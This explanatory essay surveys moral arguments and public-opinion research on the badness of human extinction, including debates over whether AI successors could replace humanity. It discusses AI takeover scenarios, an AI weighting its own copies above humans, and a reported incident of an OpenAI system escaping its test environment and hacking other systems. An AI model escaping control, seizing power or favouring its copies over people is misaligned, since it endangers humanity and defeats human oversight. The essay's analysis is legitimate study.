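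Hendrycks's main argument does not assume that anyone wants extinction. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge permanently. Utilitarians who thought this would sacrifice an enormous amount of future happiness might release AI systems capable of taking control, and accept some risk that humans would die out. Hendrycks reports that the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and that Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought has suggested that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

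Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence an insider threat. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government might reasonably block that influence. Controls on who can release a powerful AI system would protect the public from the act he fears, whatever the motive, without requiring officials to judge researchers by their moral theories.

### "X-risk" and "hx-risk"

Hendrycks says that Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished between "x-risk" and "hx-risk". On his account, x-risk threatens all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, while hx-risk threatens humans in particular. A future in which blissful AI systems replaced humanity would then be a huge hx-risk but hardly an x-risk. He adds that utilitarians treat preventing x-risk as the overriding priority and human survival as a secondary concern.

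Bostrom's FAQ, which carries the institute's name, supports much of this because it defines humanity broadly, though it does not use the term "hx-risk" and includes the proviso about the successors' quality of life. Bostrom also says that, given certain assumptions, reducing existential risk is a dominant moral priority, but only through "deontologically permissible methods", meaning methods that break no moral rule, such as the rule against killing. A strict utilitarian would not accept this restriction on methods.

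Other longtermists have used the word "human" just as broadly. In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill apply it to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres points out that two people can agree that human extinction would be terrible even if only one of them wants *Homo sapiens* to survive. If an AI that killed all *Homo sapiens* counted as our descendant and had that moral status, humans in this broad sense would not be extinct. Torres says the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone.

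Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object more broadly that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines it by the loss of very large amounts of value instead of by human extinction. They also say that the approach's utilitarian and longtermist assumptions don't represent what most people value. This doesn't show that the assumptions are false, but it is a good reason for anyone who warns the public about existential risk to say whose survival they mean.

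The belief that AI should inherit the world even if humans go extinct is usually called "AI successionism", a term that can also mislead. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who reject this belief still want posthumans to replace the biological species, and hope to become those posthumans themselves, for instance by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Whether that would count as survival depends partly on whether the people who began the process would still exist at the end. If they did, they would not lose their lives as they would if separate AI systems replaced them, although *Homo sapiens* might disappear in both cases.

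### Replies to Hendrycks

In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter replied that even someone who wants blissful AI has no reason to build an uncontrolled one. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not pursue the goals its makers intended, would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's wellbeing, human or artificial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes the stronger prediction that an AI that wiped out humanity would neither want other happy minds around nor become happy itself.

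Another commenter was less sure, and pointed out that an AI with the goal of maximising its own wellbeing might achieve it very well and kill everyone as a side effect. That is possible, but someone would first have to succeed in giving it that goal. A single happy machine would also be less valuable than a flourishing civilisation, unless its happiness were astronomically great.

Others in the discussion noted that AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer, and that utilitarians can therefore want humans to survive and stay in control. Utilitarians also have a reason to be patient, because surviving humans can study whether AI systems are sentient and create happy ones later, while a mistake that led to human extinction could not be corrected. By Bostrom's reasoning, waiting a thousand years to find out would lose about a millionth of the value of the future.

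This reason to wait for evidence answers the charge that total utilitarians should welcome an uncontrolled AI today. It does not fully answer Hendrycks, because it no longer applies once the evidence arrives. It is also weaker for a utilitarian who expects humans to decide the matter badly and permanently, as in Hendrycks's example of the vote.

One commenter's main complaint was that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusion, when slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is partly fair, since people who stand to lose from a principle are poor judges of it. But philosophers often treat a shocking implication as evidence against a theory, as many do with the repugnant conclusion, and the idea that killing everyone might be an improvement is at least as shocking.

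Impartiality between species is also probably not the source of the problem, because the total view implies that it could be better to kill eight billion humans and replace them with happier humans. Someone can hold that an AI's pain matters as much as an equal human pain and still deny that creating happy beings makes up for killing others. Hendrycks would have a stronger case if he attacked this kind of compensation instead of impartiality.

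### Hendrycks's alternative

Hendrycks proposes a theory, Eigenism, on which each individual should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely connected they are to that individual. For example, parents may put their children first while still caring about strangers. He thinks this would let people give AI systems moral consideration without letting those systems take over.

If each future AI system counts for only a ten-thousandth as much as a living human, the interests of 10¹⁶ of them would still amount to those of 10¹² humans, and would outweigh everyone now alive. Avoiding this result requires a limit on the total weight of a large group of distant beings. Such a limit has drawbacks. A commenter on the forum reported that, by a table in Hendrycks's paper, a family dog has about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The commenter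 also asked whether the theory would justify favouring one's own sex or race, while noting that Hendrycks denies that it supports racism.

Giving the theory to AIs may also be risky. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) tries to determine what an AI has reason to care about, given that it can be copied, paused, branched or merged. An AI seems more closely connected to its own copies than to any human. If it weighted wellbeing by connection, and its copies were sentient, it might put them first. Hendrycks could reply that AI systems trained on human culture are also closely connected to people, but that connection would have to be very close to protect humans if the AI had a billion copies.

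### Moral and empirical disagreements

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether an uncontrolled AI would care about wellbeing, whether a delay would make AI safer, and how many employees of AI companies would accept human extinction. An anonymous survey could answer the last question much better than Critch's estimates do. The dispute over sentience is only partly empirical, because researchers could know exactly how an AI works and still disagree about whether it has experiences.

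If an uncontrolled AI killed all humans and built a civilisation without sentient beings, the outcome would be bad on every ground in the table. Total utilitarians would object to the loss of the future and contractualists to the killing, but if both expected this outcome, they could support the same safeguards. If there were evidence that the successors would be sentient and happy, some total utilitarians would see replacement as an improvement, while contractualists would still object to the killing.

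Barnett's exchange with one of his critics came down to a moral disagreement of this kind. The critic said he valued the continuation of human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed all of humanity. Barnett said he cared about particular living people and, beyond them, about the wellbeing of whoever comes to exist, but had no special concern for the human species. They agreed that they valued different things, and better evidence about AI would not have changed that.

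## What the public thinks: experiments on the badness of extinction

Barnett suspects that most people care little about the human species as such. Parfit predicted that most people would consider the deaths of the first 99 per cent of humanity a greater loss than the deaths of the last 1 per cent, and psychologists published the first test of this prediction in 2019. Surveys can show which of the philosophers' reasons people already accept and how easily their judgements change, but they can't establish whether extinction would be bad.

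### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said that it would. In their main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no deaths and 80 per cent or that between 80 and 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues describe those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

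Each participant saw either this basic comparison or an altered version of it. In one version, the catastrophes kill zebras instead of people. In another, they leave people alive but unable to have children. In a third, the catastrophes still kill people, but participants are also reminded to consider the long-term consequences, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members but not from losing all of them. In the utopian version, humanity will eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone dies.

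The table gives the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
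| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample contained 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. (The paper gives a total of 2,507 lay participants, although the samples it describes add up to 2,485.) The last column comes from 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers found them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups.

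Parfit was right about most people, since roughly four in five members of the public thought that the first 80 per cent of deaths made the bigger difference. As the researchers had expected, most people devoted to reducing existential risk share Parfit's own view that the final 20 per cent matter more. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate them. They could also have learned it after they became involved, since anyone active in effective altruism has probably met Parfit's argument.

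### What each change isolates

The researchers suspected that people focus on the victims, so they asked about zebras, for which participants would presumably feel less sympathy. More people then found extinction uniquely bad. But this may be partly because people value a wild species differently from a human population. Conservation campaigns teach us to worry about the last few members of a species, whereas we usually think of humans as individuals.

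Sterilisation removes the deaths but still ends humanity if it affects everyone. Replacing death with sterilisation doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States the share rose by only ten percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Even when nobody died, most participants in both countries thought sterilising the first 80 per cent made a bigger difference than sterilising the remaining 20. A contractualist could explain this by the larger number of people who lose the chance to have children. This version does not test what people think of everyone choosing to have no children, because the catastrophe sterilises people without their consent. Someone might object strongly to forced sterilisation but have no objection to that choice.

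The reminder doesn't change the facts of the comparison, so its effect suggests that many people had not thought about recovery. Participants might also have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. No version reminds participants of the victims' suffering or suggests that the future might be worse than the present, so the experiment tests only prompts that favour Parfit's conclusion.

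The utopian version had the largest effect, but it changes several things at once. It says that survivors will recover and that their descendants will have a long and happy future. It also says that if everyone dies, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which the other versions don't mention. A total utilitarian would point to the lost happiness, and Frick to the lost knowledge and culture. The experiment doesn't show which of these persuaded people.

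The earlier survey of 183 Americans offers some evidence that happiness matters to how bad people think extinction would be. People who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, respondents expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so most people who answer the basic question probably don't imagine a utopia.

Schubert and colleagues also suggest that careful thought leads people to find extinction uniquely bad, because participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. The relationship was modest, with odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States, and people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert draws the safer conclusion that people's views on the subject may be relatively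 unstable, partly because most have seldom thought about it.

### What the basic question can't detect

A person who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad may still think it involves a great further loss. With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Suppose someone thinks the end of humanity is as bad as 4 billion deaths, on top of the deaths themselves. For that person, going from 80 to 100 per cent is as bad as 5.6 billion deaths, which is still less than 6.4 billion, so they would give the same answer as an equivalence theorist. Only people who value humanity's continuation at more than 4.8 billion deaths would answer differently. So the 23 per cent in Britain are those who see an enormous further loss, and the experiment does not show how many of the others see a smaller one.

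It also leaves out people who did not give the expected ranking, who made up 17 per cent of the British participants and a third of the Oxford students in the basic version. Some may have misunderstood the question, but others may have thought it would be better for everyone to die than for a few to live among the ruins. The broad pattern remains if we count every British participant, though the shares who found extinction uniquely bad fall to 19 per cent in the basic version, 40 per cent for zebras, 38 per cent for sterilisation, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent for utopia.

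### A longer humanity or a larger one

Frick thinks a long history is better than a short one containing the same number of happy lives, and Handfield disagrees. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, put a similar choice to the public. One example compares a million people at a time for 300,000 years with a billion people at a time for 300 years. If everyone lives to be a hundred, each history contains three billion lives, and the researchers told participants that happiness was equal too. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity.

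This suggests that people care about continuation as well as total wellbeing, but the poster reporting the result gives no sample size or measure of how strong the preference was. People might also prefer the longer history only because fewer would suffer in its last generation, which has a million people instead of the shorter history's billion. A better test would make the last generation equally large in both. Coleman and colleagues planned a further study of whether people want humanity to continue because this gives their own lives meaning, as Scheffler's account would predict.

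People don't treat future lives as worthless, though. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to Frick's view that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. Participants wanted both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. Strangely, they even preferred to raise the average in a miserable world by adding people who suffered slightly less than everyone else. When asked to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total.

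According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants generally preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but the preference weakened when the numbers rose into the millions and billions. The Center campaigns for giving priority to reducing suffering, so it has a reason to stress this finding. The finding is still a problem for anyone who hopes to win public support by citing an estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, because that argument counts each additional life as much as the last.

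### How bad, how likely and how important

The fullest evidence about public priorities comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 2,147 people, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. In three of these studies, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within about a century would be bad, between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The earlier survey's figure of 78 per cent may be higher because its participants could answer only "bad" or "not bad".

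American participants also rated reasons for thinking extinction bad. They most strongly endorsed three: all human progress would be lost, we have a duty to protect future generations, and the people dying would suffer. So people seem to combine several of the grounds that philosophers treat as rivals. In separate questions, participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

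The median estimate of the chance of human extinction within a hundred years was 5 per cent among American participants and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. In both countries, most participants set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

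If extinction would kill eight billion people, a 5 per cent chance of it means 400 million expected deaths, without counting any future people. That is a reason to give it priority over other problems, but a government also needs to know how much it can lower the risk. Public money is better spent on a cheap programme that would remove a smaller risk than on a 5 per cent risk that nobody can change. Nearly all participants (92 per cent) thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, though Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that many may still have doubted whether anyone knows which measures would work.

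How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on whether they have to compare it with other issues. When asked about it alone, 63 per cent of American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Participants' median answer was that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on this, compared with the 2 per cent they believed it was spending. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

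People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.7, compared with about 2.3 if people had ranked it at random. Many people must therefore have put extinction close to the top or the bottom. A campaign may find plenty of committed supporters even though the average person ranks the issue below homelessness.

### Attempts to change people's priorities

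Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of persuading people to give extinction higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The researchers hoped this would make participants notice how much worse extinction would be. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when participants then divided priority between extinction and five current issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

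In another experiment, with 568 people, some took a short course in expected value. They learned to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most understood the method, but their priorities did not change. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people who had not taken the course. Perhaps practising on unlikely disasters made them think of extinction as unlikely too. Their threshold for making extinction the top priority stayed about the same, so the course made them less likely to think that the risk met it.

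Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale, people who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the city experiment, leaning slightly towards prioritising extinction risk, and −0.68 in the expected-value experiment, leaning towards current issues. The two groups were made up of different people and answered two months apart, so chance differences between them may explain some of the gap. But the first group had also just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and a vivid description like that may influence people more than a lesson in expected-value arithmetic.

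### Who answers, and what they imagine

Most participants in these studies had signed up to take paid surveys on the website Prolific. In Schubert and colleagues' British sample, the average age was 37 and only 35 per cent were women. Because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, comparisons between the versions are fairly reliable for that group. The percentages are less reliable as estimates for the wider public, so the result doesn't show that exactly 23 per cent of Britons find extinction uniquely bad. The Chinese figures come from only 143 people, after the researchers excluded 59 others who failed an attention check.

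Estimates of the risk also vary widely with the question asked. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3 per cent of people expected humanity to last a hundred years or less. Yet the journalist Stephen Beech reports that in research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end within their lifetime. The end of the world need not mean human extinction, since many religious people expect God to judge or renew the world instead. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that such beliefs help predict whether people want to prevent global dangers or ignore them. A religious argument against extinction might therefore fail to persuade someone who expects and welcomes the end.

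Another limitation of hypothetical cases is that participants don't have to make the sacrifices they endorse. A participant can say that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on preventing extinction without paying a higher tax or giving up a hospital. Participants may also not accept a case as the researchers describe it. Someone told that humanity will recover from losing 80 per cent of its members may not believe it, and will then judge a different case.

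### Messages about AI and extinction

Campaigners want to know what would persuade people to act, which is a different question from what people believe about Parfit's comparison. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

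When a method makes people choose between messages, some theme always comes last, even if every message would persuade them. Extinction's low ranking therefore doesn't show that warnings about it put anyone off. In Coleman and colleagues' ranking of issues, people also placed extinction low once they had to compare it with problems closer to home. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one can strongly affect the theme's result, as happened with mental health. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms, so it would be good for others to repeat the test.

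The test also treats existential risk as a single theme, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe as diffuse and long-term. Someone who makes the present-lives case would say the danger is neither, because it could kill the reader's own children. The test did not give different groups different reasons to prevent the same extinction, such as eight billion deaths, the loss of future generations or the end of human culture, so it cannot show which ground persuades people.

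People also appeal to children and the future to argue for developing AI. In a poll discussed in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters read the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation to ourselves, our children and our future. About 32 per cent agreed and 31 per cent disagreed. The statement they read also called AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has created, so the poll doesn't show how much the mention of children raised agreement.

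The most recent evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies. These convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. The August script instead described an OpenAI system that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This time, participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

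A real incident may well persuade people better than a prediction, but these groups can't show by how much. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, any effect sizes or who funded the work. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Its other main finding was that people in the first round supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone can want companies to report accidents because they worry about jobs, privacy or children, so support for a safety policy is weak evidence that a person fears extinction or has any view about why it would be bad.

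Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that China would not follow rules that bound American companies. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But concern for national security could also make people want the United States to develop AI faster, so appealing to it may not reliably increase support for caution.

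People can also revise how likely they think extinction is without changing how bad they think it would be. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose by only six percentage points, because most people did not change their answer. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered it.

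The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study. People who had chosen to attend the talk and had just heard him speak may have felt some pressure to agree. The share who thought that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but it had little room to rise. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But the statement calls preventing extinction "a" priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so people can agree with it without giving up other priorities.

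Better evidence may be coming. According to ORI's *The End of the World*, the US National Science Foundation is funding a project from 2025 to 2028 that will use nationally representative surveys and test different messages about extinction. The project's researchers call the existing literature "scanty" and also want to study people who are indifferent to extinction or would welcome it.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

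Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

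Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, since people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who read the headlines, a difference that could easily have been chance.

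In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. More surprisingly, they rated the two about equally serious if they occurred. They may consider discrimination or job losses as bad as extinction, but a ten-point scale makes it hard to express a large difference, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. But the critics' complaint is partly about legislators' time, newspaper space and research funding, which are limited even though a respondent can give every danger a high score. A parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on biased hiring software.

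## How advocates chose their argument, 2020 to 2025

Most of this research appeared after campaigners had decided how to describe the danger. They could choose among several reasons why human extinction would be bad, and the reason that moved an advocate most was not always the one most likely to move an audience. Five well-known texts from 2020 to 2025 deal with this problem differently.

### Ord's five grounds

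Toby Ord begins *The Precipice* (2020) by writing, "If all goes well, human history is just beginning," because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. In the second chapter, he gives a much wider range of reasons for preventing existential catastrophe. If a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic ended humanity this century, seven billion people would die early, and he thinks nobody needs a moral theory to see that this would be terrible. He then argues that future people matter as much as present ones, just as a stranger in Kenya matters as much as one in Oxford.

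Ord's appeal to the past draws on a conversation with his parents. When his daughter was born, he realised how much they had done for him and apologised that he could never repay them. They answered that people don't repay their parents but do the same for their own children. He adds that humanity has traditions to preserve, and that it can make amends for its past genocides and the ecosystems it has ruined only if it survives.

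He also judges humanity as if it were a single impulsive adolescent who takes risks without thinking about the long life ahead. In his view, neglecting existential risk shows a lack of "civilisational virtues" such as prudence and patience. Lastly, humans may be the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong, which would give their survival cosmic significance.

A reader who rejects the total view may still accept one of the many other grounds, such as a debt to earlier generations. But some of the grounds depend on others. Ignoring a danger is imprudent only if there is something to lose, so the appeals to virtue and to cosmic significance work only alongside another reason to think something valuable would be lost. Ord allows that civilisational virtues may just be a useful way of diagnosing humanity's faults. He is most confident about the reasons that concern the present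 and the future, and he says the future is his main reason for working on the subject. He adds in *The Precipice* that there is "already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects".

For readers who remain unsure, Ord points out that if humanity spends heavily on its safety without needing to, it wastes some money, but if it neglects a real duty, it can't undo the result. He thinks that even someone who expects the future to be bad should want humanity to survive until people know more. This argument assumes that later generations will be free to act on what they learn, which they would not be under a permanent dictatorship.

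### Future people, or everyone you know

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes future people central to its argument. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review, MacAskill fills three pages with small human figures, each representing 10 billion people, to show how many people may be yet to come. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), MacAskill summarises the longtermism he defends in the book as the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. He does not go as far there as strong longtermists, who claim that protecting those interests must come before everything else.

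Even this modest claim needs a further premise to apply to extinction, because someone who accepts Roberts's existence condition could agree with MacAskill's summary and still deny that an empty world would be worse for future people.

Alexander, a popular blogger, published his post in April 2022, four months before MacAskill's book. He complained that many discussions of AI began by asking people to care as much about their descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves, even though AI might soon kill the people listening. He preferred to tell them that "you and everyone you know might die". Listeners would then argue about whether the danger was real, which he considered the most important question, rather than about whether anyone can predict the distant future.

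Alexander also thought that a careful person who looked only a century ahead would usually support the same work as a longtermist. To make the two disagree, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option does as much good as saving 100 million lives, and only someone who also counts future generations has a clear reason to prefer preventing the war. He doubted that donors ever face such choices. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 7,000 lives. Health charities could save that many for $30 million, but he expected the same money to lower the risk by much more than one in a million.

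Eli Lifland, whose estimates put extinction prevention roughly level with other causes, disputed this in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. Paying $30 million to reduce extinction risk by one in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points. That is only three times the highest price for funders in the proposal he used, so it is not obvious that donors could do much better.

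The post *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* (2022) gives an example of how the choice of argument affects a conversation. On his podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen asked MacAskill whether reasoning about consequences breaks down for enormous populations, and whether it can explain the value of the arts. The writer thought Cowen would have had none of these reservations if MacAskill had only argued for reducing extinction risk. That may be so, but Cowen might have questioned the size of the risk instead.

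### A sentence and a book about AI

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion.

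The signatories did not have to agree on why extinction would be bad. A total utilitarian could sign because of the lost future, and a contractualist because of the people AI would kill. They didn't have to agree on a remedy either, so people who wanted to stop building advanced AI could sign alongside people who were building it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center, had found the wording. Three years later, in *Suicidal Compassion*, he attacked the total view, one of the moral theories that wording had suited.

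Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they mean this literally and hope to rally decision-makers and ordinary people. Hardly anyone rejects the moral premise they need, but their prediction is far stronger than anything the 2023 signatories endorsed. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, praised the book's proposals but said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction.

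Shanahan's position is reasonable, since even a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. But a lower estimate of the risk makes Bostrom's gamble on longer lives easier to defend. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the risk exceeds even the 97 per cent limit in Bostrom's simplest model, so someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive should oppose the launch. A reader who puts the risk at 10 per cent needs a reason beyond those lifespans to oppose it.

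Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a bestseller, but sales don't show which readers they persuaded. In his *Book Review*, Alexander contrasted them with campaigners who prefer a moderate, gradual approach. Each side believes its message and doesn't want to adjust it for publicity, but each also thinks its own message is the better publicity. That coincidence is a good reason to distrust both sides' confidence about what works.

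### A monitoring system and a vault

Whether advocates can safely leave future lives out of their argument depends on what they want people to support. Suppose that spending $1 billion on monitoring for engineered diseases would lower the risk of extinction over the next twenty years by 0.01 percentage points. That would save an expected 800,000 people now alive, at $1,250 each. It would also save an expected 10¹² future lives, if humanity's survival would lead to 10¹⁶ of them. Either benefit supports the project, so an advocate can make a good argument for it without mentioning the future.

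Now suppose that for $100 million someone could fill vaults with seeds, tools and technical manuals, to help survivors rebuild after a worldwide collapse of civilisation. Let the chance of such a collapse this century be 1 per cent. If survivors without the vaults would fail to recover one time in ten, and the vaults would halve that rate, the probability that they make the difference is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

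The vaults would reduce the risk five times as much as the monitoring does, at a tenth of the cost, so on the future-centred case they are fifty times as good a use of money. Even if recovery led to only four more centuries of human life, or about 32 billion lives, the vaults would save an expected 16 million of them for about $6 each. But they would save hardly anyone now alive, because they would be useful only after the collapse had killed billions of people, and most of the benefit would come generations later.

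The estimate of how often survivors would fail to rebuild civilisation may be too high. Ord points out that civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and that survivors could reuse the iron in old railway tracks instead of smelting ore. If survivors failed only one time in a hundred, the vaults would cost about $60 per future life, which is still cheap.

The table compares the main argument in each text and whether it would justify the vaults.

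| Text | Moral premise | Most important prediction | Justifies the vaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Any of several, but chiefly the value of the future | People can greatly reduce this century's risks | Yes |
| MacAskill | Future people's interests matter greatly | People today can improve the far future | Yes |
| Alexander | It would be terrible for everyone alive to die | A catastrophe is fairly likely within decades | No |
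| Center for AI Safety | Extinction would be very bad, for whatever reason | AI might cause it | Depends on the signatory's reason |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | It would be terrible for everyone alive to die | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | No |

The vaults can be defended without the total view. They would preserve knowledge that earlier generations worked for, so Ord's appeal to the past supports them, as does Frick's belief that humanity has final value. Advocates who distrust estimates of 10¹⁶ future lives can therefore still argue for the vaults, provided they appeal to more than present lives.

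### What else the present-lives case leaves out

Permanent dystopia is an even clearer example. If a totalitarian government took over the world in 2040 and could never lose power, the present-lives case would cover the decades of suffering by people now alive, but not the suffering of anyone after them. If it took over in 2150, the present-lives case would not cover any of the suffering. MacAskill thinks much of the future's expected value could be lost if people make AI safe but use it to lock in bad values permanently. Since the 2023 statement mentions only extinction, someone could endorse it without caring about that danger.

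People can object to a permanent dystopia without accepting the total view, because people would exist in it and live badly. Ord similarly argues that most theories on which it doesn't matter whether future people exist still give us reason to prevent a collapse without recovery. He thinks these theories have much the same practical implications as his own, because almost anything that could cause extinction could also destroy civilisation. Person-affecting theorists must still deal with the non-identity problem.

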